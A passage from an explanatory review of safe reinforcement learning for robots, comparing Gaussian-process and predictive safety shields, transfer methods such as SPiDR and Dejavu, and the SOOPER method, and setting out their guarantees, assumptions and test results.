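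The tests covered ten simulated tasks, with five runs each. By the end of training, no test run with the shield broke a limit. Violations occurred early on, before there was enough data to estimate the model's uncertainty. Protection matters most at the start on a real robot, so an engineer would want to record data under the backup controller before learning begins.

Enforcing safety sometimes reduced the reward. In a task where a cart had to balance a pole while moving at a set speed, the shielded policy earned 30.7, compared with 65.1 for a shield that knew the exact dynamics and 152.0 for constrained policy optimisation, which broke the limits in 2 per cent of runs. With the hopping robot, the shield intervened at every step. The robot earned the 1,000 points available for staying upright but never hopped forward, because the invariant set was too small to allow any other behaviour.

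The policy trains without the shield on short imagined runs in the learned model, and each run ends at the first violation. Ending the run discourages unsafe behaviour, but these runs do not include the shield's interventions. Some safeguard mismatch therefore remains, even though the shield is active on the robot throughout. At the end of training, the policies were still unsafe without the shield.

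### Replanning when the safeguard blocks the way

In *Predictive Safety Shield for Dyna-Q Reinforcement Learning*, Jin, Krasowski and Vanneaux (2025) keep the hard guarantee and address a different problem, which is that a robot can get stuck when its safeguard intervenes too late. They use Dyna-Q, an algorithm for small, discrete environments. It stores a value for every pair of state and action, and learns a model of the environment so that it can also train on simulated experience.

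Their shield looks N steps ahead instead of waiting for the agent to propose an unsafe action. If following the policy would become unsafe within those steps, the shield copies the stored values for all nearby states and briefly trains the copy in the model, with the safeguard correcting every unsafe action. The copied values then reflect what the safeguard permits. The agent uses them to choose the best action, takes one step and repeats the process.

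In one test, the agent learned a route across a small grid, and the experimenters then blocked that route with new obstacles. Without a shield, the agent hit them. With an ordinary shield, it stopped in front of them and stayed there. With a horizon of N = 1 it found a way round, but with N = 0 it could circle endlessly. Averaged over several starting cells, the N = 1 routes were 6 per cent longer than the shortest safe ones, partly because the agent sometimes takes a random safe action to escape from loops.

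In a second test, a gate on the learned route stayed closed until the third step. The agent with the predictive shield started on a detour, turned back when the gate opened and arrived four steps before an agent retrained in the new grid. The agent with the ordinary shield did slightly better still, because waiting at the gate happened to be the best plan. If the gate had stayed shut longer, waiting would have been the worse choice.

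Jin and colleagues describe the method as robust to differences between simulation and reality, but only the learned values are allowed to be out of date. The safety check uses a separate model that must include every possible transition in the new environment. If that model lacked the new obstacles, the shield would let the agent hit them.

These grid experiments are still far from a real robot. Each decision took about a second with N = 1 and up to 1.8 seconds with N = 2, while a drone needs fifty decisions a second. Moving obstacles add a further difficulty, because an obstacle that moves one cell per step could be in any of 25 cells after the third prediction step, which is more than half of the largest grid tested.

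### What each method needs and permits

The methods differ most in what the engineer must know beforehand and in which failures remain possible when everything works as intended.

| Method | Needed in advance | Failures still permitted | Tested on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verified safeguard | Conformant model; invariant set or safe plan | None within the assumed bounds | Simulation, a few real robots |
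| SPiDR | Simulators whose disagreement reflects their real error | Violations within an average limit | Real car and four-legged robot |
| Dejavu | Safe, randomised baseline policy and many recorded runs | Violations within an average limit; a small chance of releasing an unsafe policy | Simulation |
| Sim-to-Lab-to-Real | Training rooms representative of real ones | A bounded share of runs with collisions | Simulation, real four-legged robot |
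| Gaussian-process shield | Backup controller with invariant set | A small chance of failure per run; violations before the model is reliable | Simulation |
| Predictive shield | Correct safety model and fallback controller | None while the safety model is correct | Small grids |

A limit on average harm suits harm that is minor and frequent, such as scraped walls, worn joints or exceeded speed limits. It is inadequate for a robot arm working beside a person, because one serious injury in 10,000 runs hardly changes the average. For such a hazard, a hard guarantee is worth the effort of building a conformant model, even if the safeguard covers nothing else.

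The weaker guarantees have the advantage that they can cover harm nobody knows how to model. Dejavu needs only a recorded cost for each step, so it could limit how often a kitchen robot spills soup, even though no one could write down a conformant model of how soup moves.

### Combining the methods

Wendl, As and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors*, combine safe transfer with learning on the robot. Their method, SOOPER, starts from a cautious policy that is already safe, for example one trained in simulation to withstand a range of physics. A second policy then learns on the real system, and the cautious one takes over when necessary. The rule compares costs with the budget d:

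the new policy may act if cost so far + worst-case future cost under the cautious policy < d

Suppose the budget is 10 and the robot has incurred a cost of 4. If taking the proposed action and then following the cautious policy would add at most 5 to that cost, the robot may take the action. If doing so could add 7, the cautious policy takes over.

The worst-case figure comes from a model learned from all the data so far, plus a penalty for uncertainty, so the new policy is allowed to do more as the model improves. The new policy trains in this learned model. Each run ends when the cautious policy would take over, and the new policy is credited with the reward that the cautious policy would have earned from there. It therefore learns to avoid a takeover only when it can do better by itself. Because these runs account for the safeguard, they resolve the safeguard mismatch that remains in the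 Gaussian-process method.

Wendl and colleagues prove that every run during learning meets the budget with a chosen probability, and that the policy approaches the best safe policy over time. The proof assumes a correctly calibrated model, random noise of a known kind and a safe starting policy. In tests on standard simulated benchmarks and on hardware, they report better safety and performance than competing methods.

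Other combinations look feasible, but no experiments have tested them. Tangri and Calliess point out that any training method can supply candidates for their test, including SPiDR, whose cautious policies should leave more slack and so reduce the data needed.

A verified safeguard could also stay active during that test. The safeguard would prevent the hazards its model covers, and the test would limit the average of other costs, including the number of interventions if each one counts as a cost. This requires using the same safeguard for both policies and recording the proposed actions. The proposed actions are needed because projection maps many proposals to one executed action, so the probabilities of executed actions no longer give usable weights.

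The two would also need separate data. If an engineer used the baseline's recorded runs to fit the safeguard's disturbance set and then trained candidates through that safeguard, the candidates would depend on those runs. The test requires candidates that don't depend on the recordings it uses, so the engineer would have to set some runs aside for the fit and test the candidates only on the rest.
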